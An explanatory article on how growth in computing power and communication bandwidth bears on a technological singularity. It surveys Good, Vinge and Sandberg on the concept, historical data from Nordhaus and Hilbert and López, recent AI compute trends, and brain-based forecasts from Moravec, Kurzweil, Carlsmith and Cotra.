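# Computing power, communication bandwidth and the technological singularity

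## What a singularity would be and where hardware enters the argument

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people can no longer foresee or control its course. The word goes back at least to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster pace of technology and the "essential singularity" that human history seemed to be approaching. Most later writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about. Once AI systems can design AI systems, each generation could build a better successor, perhaps in less time than the last. Accelerating progress of this kind is usually called an intelligence explosion.

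The idea of a singularity spent decades mostly in science fiction and on internet forums. Economists now model it, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that signs have emerged over the past year of AI systems speeding up AI research. Whether that feedback loop can run away depends on its inputs. Computing power is the most visible input, and the speed at which machines and people exchange information is a less visible one. Software, data, researchers and institutions are inputs too, and the dispute is over how much each input matters.

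### What Good and Vinge assumed about hardware

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

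Good expected the hardware to be a very large artificial neural network, a web of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken as the machine learns. He reckoned that electronic components would be perhaps a million times faster than neurons. But the brain works with billions of neurons in parallel, far beyond any computer of his day, so he concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well. That created a wiring problem, and he suggested putting a tiny radio transmitter and receiver into many of the units, so that two of them could connect by tuning to the same frequency. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need fewer operations and less parallel working, because the brain must spend some of its activity on redundancy to compensate for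 unreliable neurons.

Good thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. Much of his argument depends on this remark, which he made almost in passing and without a derivation. His earlier essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a similar progression, from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, to a human baby at many times the expense, to "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People would then educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Both passages assume that once a machine is near the human level, a modest amount of extra hardware adds a great deal of intelligence. In a note, however, Good wondered whether a brain above a certain size might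 run into insuperable problems of organization, as firms and countries can. He also credited the progress of his own time more to better programming than to better computers.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded" and expected the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to cause it. He listed four routes to such intelligence: intelligent computers, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to human biology. All but the biological route depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. Mainly because of that trend, he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

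Vinge did not think hardware would be enough, though. He called it probably foolish to expect human-level intelligence before computers matched the power of the brain, except in the far-fetched case of a mind running very slowly on weaker machines. Writing the software would take false starts and experiments, so he expected intelligent machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also described how the singularity might never happen. If single neurons did far more computation than most people believed, the computers of 1993 could be about ten billion times too weak. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex machines. In that scenario hardware stalls for lack of good enough software, which suggests that progress in one is hard to separate from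 progress in the other.

### Three meanings of the word

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. Three matter most for a question about hardware.

One meaning of "singularity" is unforeseeable change, which is what Vinge meant. It concerns the limits of human prediction and implies no particular growth curve, so a single jump to machines much cleverer than people might be enough. Another meaning is lasting acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In the strictest meaning, capability becomes infinite in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for this last meaning. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs, such as chips or human researchers.

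People often mix these meanings, and the results can be contradictory, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who extends the historical trend in chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future stays predictable and that the smarter machines do nothing to speed up the trend.

Exponential growth is not a singularity in either of the two senses that concern growth. If some measure of AI capability doubles every 12 months, ten doublings take ten years and a hundred take a century. The measure becomes enormous, but no point on the curve is special, because it grows by the same percentage every year.

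The curve reaches infinity on a finite date only if the doubling times shrink fast enough. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If each takes 80% as long as the one before, the total is 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Doubling times can also shrink too slowly. If they are 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months, growth gets faster without limit, but the total time has no upper bound, so capability is finite on every date.

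| Length of successive doublings | Months for the first ten | Months for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 ... | 120 | no limit |
| 12, 6, 4, 3 ... | 35.1 | no limit |
| 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 ... | 53.6 | 60 |
| 12, 6, 3, 1.5 ... | 24.0 | 24 |

Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, distinguish a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound over time, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Early data may be a poor guide to which type is under way. In the table, the 12, 6, 4, 3 schedule finishes its first ten doublings well before the 80% schedule does, but only the 80% schedule reaches infinity.

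A single equation covers most of these cases. In the version that Sandberg discusses, knowledge X grows at the rate

X′ = g · X^φ

where g is a positive constant and φ (phi) expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. When φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before, so the halving schedule corresponds to φ = 2 and the 80% schedule to a φ of about 1.32. When φ is below 1 the doublings get longer, and progress continues at a falling percentage rate.

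Good's "unquestionably" is open to doubt because progress may not accelerate even when machines can design better machines. If each generation does research 10% faster than its predecessor but the next improvement takes 20% more work to find, each generation takes about 9% longer to arrive than the last, even though machines do all the designing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates only if a 1% improvement in the methods for building AI raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%, with outside inputs constant. Diminishing returns can keep that increase below 1%. The increase may also change over time, so progress could accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

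Hardly anyone expects literally infinite growth. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers grants that physical limits would stop any such process, but replies that human thought is probably nowhere near those limits, so the process could still leave people far behind before it stopped. Sandberg treats an infinity in a model as a sign of a coming change of regime, when a factor outside the model takes over. A shortage of chips would be an obvious candidate.

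### What compute and bandwidth do

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. AI companies use compute in three ways, each at a different point in the loop.

Training compute is used to produce a model, through a long calculation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, including in trial training runs whose models are never released. Inference compute is used to run a finished model, whether it is answering a customer or working as an automated researcher. More training compute makes a model more capable directly, while the other two help indirectly, by helping human or artificial researchers find better methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, so it takes less training compute to reach a given level of capability.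 A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among these uses, so running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

Bandwidth, the number of bits a channel carries per second, is easy to confuse with latency, the delay before even a short message arrives. A truck that carries ten thousand books across a country overnight moves far more text per second than a person talking on the telephone, but a one-word question sent by truck takes two days to get a reply. Adding a second truck doubles the bandwidth without reducing the latency.

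Good described the ultraintelligent machine as largely a complicated communication system, which is why he discussed the radio transmitters. He also noted in the 1962 essay that several machines could link up and act as one, an advantage over human committees, which depend on "the slow medium of speech". Vinge expected superhuman minds to exchange information at many bandwidths, some far above speech or writing. Link capacity therefore matters at more than one scale, from the wiring inside a machine to the exchange of findings between researchers.

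### Bottlenecks, and the question itself

An input is a bottleneck when adding more of the other inputs no longer helps. A laboratory with a thousand good ideas and enough chips to test ten of them gains little from another thousand ideas. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to whole economies, where growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". How much a bottleneck limits output depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Cunningham and colleagues list human labor, data and all three uses of compute as possible bottlenecks in AI research.

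A bottleneck can change the kind of growth as well as its speed. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which is an argument about hardware alone. In this argument, processor speed doubles every two years, and machines with human-level intelligence take over processor design. Faster processors then make the designers faster, so the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and speed grows without bound within four years. This assumes that every part of the work speeds up along with the processors. In a hypothetical case, a new generation of chips, twice as fast as the last, needs nine months of thinking and three months in the factory. If only the thinking speeds up, successive generations take 12, 7.5, 5.25 and 4.1 months, and the interval never falls below three. Growth then approaches an ordinary exponential, still very fast by any historical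 standard, with speed doubling about every three months because of the factory time.

The claim that hardware decides whether there will be a singularity can therefore mean several things. One is that a singularity requires some minimum level of compute or bandwidth. Vinge came close to saying this. This claim is fairly weak, because the world may already have passed that minimum, and because a singularity could need a certain stock of chips without needing that stock to keep growing. The possibility that AI progress could accelerate on a fixed stock, through better algorithms alone, is called a software intelligence explosion.

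A much bolder claim is that hardware is sufficient, and that once machines are powerful enough, the rest will soon follow. Forecasts that predict a date from a hardware trend depend on something like this claim, including those that compare computers with the brain, as Ray Kurzweil's do. Chalmers rejected it in 2010. He thought that software was the biggest obstacle to human-level AI and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. AI has changed a great deal since then, so his view of the algorithms is dated, but his objection to forecasting from hardware trends does not depend on it.

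Hardware may instead be the input that sets the pace, which requires only that extra compute or bandwidth would currently speed up AI progress more than a comparable increase in researchers, data or ideas. This can be true even when hardware is far from sufficient, and it could change if, for instance, chips became plentiful while good research ideas stayed scarce. Evidence can then address roughly how much faster AI progress goes when compute or bandwidth rises, given current software, data and people, and whether it could keep accelerating if compute and bandwidth stopped rising.

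Several kinds of evidence bear on the answer. Historical series show how fast hardware has grown, and comparisons with the brain are attempts to estimate how much hardware intelligence needs. Growth models show what follows from assumptions about bottlenecks, and statistical estimates and experiments test some of those assumptions. Engineering limits, company records and surveys of researchers provide evidence about whether the hardware will be available and how people use it.

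## How fast computing and communication capacity have grown

Nordhaus's *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) provides the longest series on computing power, beginning with clerks doing arithmetic by hand. It covers 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computer, and estimates how fast each could calculate and what a calculation cost. Nordhaus defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers by hand in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

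No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern processor, so Nordhaus linked several tests. He rated the oldest devices by how fast they could add. For machines built between the Second World War and about 1975, he used a formula that combines memory, calculation time and word length (the number of digits a machine handles at once). For later machines, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as compressing files or playing chess. To calculate costs, he spread the price of a machine over its working life and added the cost of running it.

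By this index, computing power grew by a factor of about two trillion between 1850 and 2006, and the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Very little of this happened before the 1940s. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as fast as a skilled clerk. Progress sped up sharply around 1944, when electronic computers began to replace mechanical calculators, and from then on the price of a calculation halved about every year and a half.

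A singularity in the stricter senses needs doubling times that keep shrinking, and Nordhaus's figures do not follow that pattern. His estimates imply that the price of a calculation halved every 18 months in 1945–55, every 20, 23 and 39 months in the next three decades, every 11 months in 1985–95 and every 14 months after that. He could not explain the slowdown. Progress sped up around 1945 and again around 1985, but without the continuing acceleration that Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" would lead one to expect.

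The index links results from different tests, so large errors could build up over a trillionfold rise. To check it, Nordhaus had a colleague time 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on an ordinary Dell computer. The computer was about 470 billion times as fast as manual arithmetic. The index gives 410 billion, which is very close for a series this long. The estimates for early machines are much rougher, and some differ by a factor of three. The index also leaves out network connections, so it cannot be used to judge whether communication kept up.

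### Moore's law and the research behind it

Moore's law, often used as shorthand for all of this progress, describes only the number of transistors on a given area of chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that this number had doubled every year. Ten years later he lowered his forecast. Nordhaus gives the lower rate as a doubling every 18 months, while economists who study chip research usually take it as two years. Over 40 years, doubling every two years multiplies density by about a million, while doubling every 18 months multiplies it by about a hundred million. Computing performance can also grow faster than density. From 1982 to 2001, Nordhaus's measure of computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would imply.

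Sustaining the steady doubling of transistor density has required more and more researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many as it did in the early 1970s. They treat growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity, so if density keeps doubling on schedule while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the annual decline in semiconductor research productivity as about 6.8%, which halves productivity roughly every ten years.

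Chip research still gave good returns. Density doubled about 20 times in four decades of Moore's law, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with nearly five doublings of density. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, use the estimates by Bloom and colleagues to conclude that returns have diminished much less in hardware research than in other sectors.

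But the effort had to keep growing. The 18-fold figure implies that each doubling took, on average, roughly 16% more work than the one before. With a constant workforce, chip density would have doubled about ten times in four decades instead of 20 times, a thousandfold gain rather than a millionfold one. In the equation X′ = g · X^φ from the previous section, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.8, below the value of 1 at which growth is exponential. Chip density grew exponentially because companies kept hiring, so Moore's law is not an example of self-sustaining acceleration.

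### Computing against communication, 1986 to 2007

The best-known comparison of computing with communication is Martin Hilbert and Priscila López's inventory of 60 kinds of technology, including books, vinyl records, hard disks, telephones and graphics chips. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) describes the inventory, which covers 1986 to 2007 and draws on more than 1,100 sources. Hilbert and López essentially multiplied the number of devices of each kind by the performance of one device. For computing, they counted the instructions per second that all machines could carry out if they ran all the time. For communication, they counted the information people actually sent, in bits compressed as tightly as the methods of 2007 allowed. A line that carries the same signals with better compression therefore counts as carrying more information.

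USC's *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011) summarized the first results, which showed general-purpose computing growing by 58% a year, two-way telecommunication by 28% and storage by 23%. Broadcasting grew by only 6% a year, about as fast as the world economy. Hilbert and López later revised the rates to 61% for computing, 25% for storage and 7% for broadcasting, and left telecommunication at 28%.

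Compounded over the 21 years from 1986 to 2007, growth of 58% a year multiplied computing capacity by about 14,900 (1.58^21), while growth of 28% a year multiplied telecommunication capacity by about 180 (1.28^21). Storage grew by a factor of 77 and broadcasting by a factor of 3.4. For each bit sent over two-way networks, the world's computers could carry out about 80 times as many instructions in 2007 as in 1986.

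The usual conclusion is that the cost of computing fell faster than the cost of communication. If so, it makes sense to process data where they are and send only the results, and a system of many distant computers will tend to be limited more by its links than by its processors. The inventory supports this conclusion only indirectly, because it records quantities, not prices. It also measures computers by their full capacity but networks by their actual traffic. Traffic may have grown more slowly than computing capacity because links were expensive, or because people did not yet have much to send.

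Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion*, split the same data into three seven-year periods. The multiples in the table follow from his annual rates.

| Period | Computing, growth per year | Telecommunication, growth per year | Computing multiplied by | Telecommunication multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 47% | 7.7% | 15 | 1.7 |
| 1993–2000 | 82% | 24.9% | 66 | 4.7 |
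| 2000–2007 | 56% | 55.7% | 22 | 22 |

Nearly all of the gap between computing and telecommunication opened before 2000. Once broadband and optical fiber spread, telecommunication capacity grew as fast as general-purpose computing, so the average for 1986 to 2007 is a poor guide to later growth. The slow growth of communication capacity before 2000 is not necessarily a permanent limit of the technology.

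### The growth of AI hardware

Recent figures focus on the hardware that AI companies use, and most come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It estimates that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run on its list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

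The world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly than that. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, fitted a trend to the AI computing power sold each quarter since 2022, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months; *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives an uncertainty range of six to eight months. A newer estimate from Epoch AI is lower, with quarterly additions growing roughly sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a doubling every nine months. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

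| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5 months |
| World AI computing capacity | since 2022 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| New AI capacity added each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | up to 2025 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data center | since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
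| Power capacity of the largest AI data center | since mid-2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |

The supercomputer figure comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The data center figures come from Epoch AI for computing and its *AI data centers* for power. All six rates are well above the historical norm. According to Nordhaus, for instance, the world's fastest conventional supercomputer improved by 87% a year, or a little under twofold, between 1993 and 2006.

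Training compute cannot grow faster than the stock of chips forever. A company's largest training run can outpace the world's chip supply only if the company takes a larger share of that supply, trains for longer or gets more calculation out of each chip, and each of these has a limit. Anyone who extends the fivefold trend for another decade is therefore assuming that growth in the stock of chips will speed up to match it.

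There is no equally current series for communication. Hilbert and López's telecommunication data stop in 2007, and Epoch's figures cover chips and electricity. Even in its best period, 2000 to 2007, telecommunication grew by a factor of only 1.56 a year. Had it kept that pace until 2026, it would still have grown more slowly than the stock of AI chips, which grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year. The comparison is loose, because AI chips started from a small base and much of their traffic runs over links inside data centers, which telecommunication statistics do not count.

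### Better chips or more of them

Computing capacity grows when machines improve or when people buy more of them. Hilbert's breakdown shows that most of the growth from 1986 to 2007 came from improvement. The number of general-purpose computers grew by 8% a year and the performance of each by 49%, so additional machines accounted for only about one doubling in six.

In AI, far more of the growth comes from buying more hardware. The newsletter Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that the number of chips in leading systems grew by a factor of 1.6 a year while total performance grew by a factor of 2.5. Performance per chip therefore also grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so more chips and better chips contributed equally. Size accounts for a larger share of the growth in the data center records. If power doubles every ten months and computing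 every seven, about seven of every ten doublings in computing come from building larger sites, and the rest come from doing more calculation per watt.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and gives a forecast of roughly double the 2025 figure for 2026. Not all of this spending goes to AI, so the totals show the scale of investment but not the cost of the chip stock.

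If the companies stopped raising their spending and bought the same number of chips at the same price each year, new capacity would grow only as fast as the chips improved, about 1.6 times a year. It would double about every 18 months instead of every nine. That slower pace is close to the one Nordhaus found for the decades after 1945. The exceptional speed of recent years therefore depends on growing budgets. Finance, electricity and manufacturing may limit that growth, as a later section explains. Even the slower pace would depend on a research effort that has had to grow for half a century.

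### Tests for an approaching economic singularity

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) identifies which economic statistics should change first if computing is about to transform the economy. In the paper's model, labor and information capital, such as computers and software, together produce all output. Information capital improves quickly, while labor grows slowly or not at all.

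The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital and labor. If it is below 1, cheap computing cannot make up for scarce labor, and growth in output per person eventually falls to zero. If it is above 1, producers keep shifting toward information capital, whose share of income approaches 100%. Information capital then produces more information capital, and growth rises without limit. In Nordhaus's simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labor force and technology that improves capital by 10% a year, growth exceeds the range of the chart after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that the economy accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation stays constant. This differs from Good's process, in which machines speed up innovation itself.

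Nordhaus also considered consumers, who could speed up growth by spending ever more of their income on goods whose production improves quickly. In American data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929, the share of spending tended to shrink where prices fell fastest, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1% a year. For production, he checked six signs of an approaching singularity.

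| Sign of an approaching singularity | Finding for the United States |
|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous: estimates are close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | No: growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Yes: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
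| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Yes, although the share of computer equipment had recently fallen |
| Hidden productivity gains, visible in industries outside information technology | No |

Nordhaus then estimated when a singularity would occur if the two positive trends continued. He defined it as economic growth above 20% a year, which his simulation reaches once capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share keeps rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information capital gives a date more than a century away. He called such projections primitive. They are weak tests of a singularity because they assume that past trends continue at a steady pace, while the hypothesis is that the pace will change.

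Those data end around 2015, before large language models. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues the exercise with monthly updates, but keeps only three of Nordhaus's six tests. It drops two because the quantities are hard to measure, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because theory does not settle which way the ratio should move. The ratio could rise if companies build up capital before automation raises output, but it could fall in a fully automated economy if each unit of capital produces more and more. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

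The lab also follows measures such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12 indicators. On July 1, 2026, it graded six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence, and found no decisive evidence overall. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for years, and because the lab compares recent values with the 2010 level, the continuation of an old trend can receive the top grade. Output, total factor productivity and output per hour, the measures on which a singularity would matter most to ordinary people, showed no break.

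*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a more optimistic interpretation that February, based on a doubling in 2025. One good year is weak evidence of a change in trend, and the lab's July figures do not support one.

### Why the trends do not settle the cause

From the 1940s to the early 2000s, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of more than a hundred billion, yet American productivity growth was slowing for much of that time. This is evidence against the idea that enough cheap computing alone sets off an economic explosion, but it does not prove that computing has little effect. Nordhaus noted in 2007 that computers, software and office equipment made up only 0.1% of the capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000. Even very rapid progress in such a small part of the economy adds little to the total. The same progress would add more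 now that companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in computing.

Economic statistics also may not give much warning of an intelligence explosion. If AI progress accelerates only once machines can do most of the research, the years before that point could look ordinary. Nordhaus's tests are better suited to detecting the gradual shift from labor to capital that his model describes.

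The effect of compute on AI progress is hard to isolate because so much else grew alongside it. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the training compute needed for a given performance by about two-thirds a year since 2012. Physical compute and algorithms have therefore both improved severalfold a year. A chart of AI capability would rise steeply whether the gains came mainly from compute, mainly from algorithms, or from algorithms that improved only because researchers had more compute for testing them.

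Advances in AI software can also drive growth in hardware. Epoch AI observes that the sixfold growth in new AI capacity in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Seeing what these models could do gave companies good reason to order more chips. Chips and capability rose together that year, but part of the rise in chips was a response to the capability. The series can't show how AI would progress if compute stood still while research continued, because it contains no such period for frontier AI.

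## Forecasts that compare computers with the brain

Forecasters can use hardware growth to date human-level AI only if they know how much hardware it requires. The brain is the only known example of human-level intelligence, so several forecasters have used it as the target. They estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, choose a price at which equivalent hardware would be affordable, and extend the price trend of computing to find the year when the hardware reaches that price.

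If the brain performs B operations per second and an affordable computer performs C, affordable computers will match the brain after log₂(B/C) doublings in speed. A tenfold error in the brain estimate shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, or five years if computing speed doubles every 18 months. A forecaster can therefore be quite wrong about the brain's speed and still get a reasonable date, as long as the trend continues and hardware is what limits AI.

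### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's law

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did some of the same work. He described the retina as detecting edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

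Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, played like a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction.

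Moravec expected humanlike machines only when the hardware cost about $1,000, because nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to do one person's work. AI programs in 1998 ran on about 5 × 10^8 instructions per second, a factor of 200,000 below his estimate for the brain. Closing that gap takes 17.6 doublings, which would finish in 2024 if each took 18 months, or in 2033 if each took two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach that level before 2030.

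The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher target in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which each generation of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so the growth rate itself rises. A single technology, such as the vacuum tube, eventually reaches its limits, but he expected another to replace it each time. He predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045.

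Kurzweil based the 2045 date on a projection of how much computing power money would buy. He estimated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, equivalent to ten billion human brains. A trillion dollars' worth of these machines would have a billion times the computing power of all humanity. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 calculations per second in 25 years takes 33 doublings, or one every nine months. If the price of computing halved only every two and a half years, 25 years would bring ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain.

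### The range of brain estimates

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) compared several ways of estimating how many FLOP per second would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do. Carlsmith, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts to see how far the evidence could narrow the estimates.

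| Method | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Model the signals between neurons, and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scale up Moravec's estimate for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scale up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scale up image-recognition networks | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Compare the brain's internal communication with that of supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Apply a physical limit on computing with the brain's 20 watts | at most about 7 × 10^21 |

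Carlsmith gave the most weight to an estimate based on modeling the brain's signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modeling them all takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

The ranges are wide because neuroscientists cannot reliably measure what a neuron computes in a living, behaving animal, so they do not know how much detail a model can leave out. One very detailed neural network model of a single neuron implies about 10^21 FLOP per second for the brain, while noise and redundancy among neurons suggest that far less could be enough. Moravec's figure has a similar problem, since the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. The whole brain is also from a thousand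 to a million times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use.

Estimates based on communication do not narrow the range much. The research group AI Impacts produced the figure in the table by estimating how much signaling the brain does and multiplying by the usual ratio of calculation to communication in supercomputers. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano judged that the brain's communication capacity was no better than that of one Nvidia V100 chip, which suggests 10^14 FLOP per second or less. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate.

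He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 is below 10%. The two numbers differ by a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that is 30 years, which is too wide a range to forecast the decade.

### Cotra's biological anchors

All of these numbers describe the hardware needed to run a finished mind. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, asked what it would cost to train one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For most of her estimates she used the formula

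training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is the compute the model uses to process as much experience as a person takes in during one second. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model did well. The last term is the number of training examples, which rises with P, the number of adjustable values in the model. K and α are constants, and Cotra put α at about 0.8.

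Cotra took F to be about 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. She was most uncertain about H, the horizon. A model that learns by predicting the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to manage long projects might need months of experience for each lesson. She considered horizons from one second to 32 years, which changes the computation needed for training by a factor of up to a billion.

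Cotra's simplest anchor is the human lifetime. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000, giving 10^27 FLOP, because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading, for example. She then lowered the probability of amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since nobody had built a transformative model with them, and this raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

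Cotra converted an amount of compute into a date by forecasting when somebody could afford it. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

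In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that Ajeya Cotra expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP. Reaching 10^28 FLOP, 100,000 times as much, takes about nine years at the slower rate and five at the faster. The last two columns of the table repeat this calculation for each anchor, assuming constant growth.

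| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 3.6 times a year | Year reached at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome (as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes) | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
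| Neural network, horizon of months to years | 10^38 | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| All of animal evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. Her dates are later than the table's because growth slows in her model as prices and budgets approach their limits. She estimated about an 8% chance of a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

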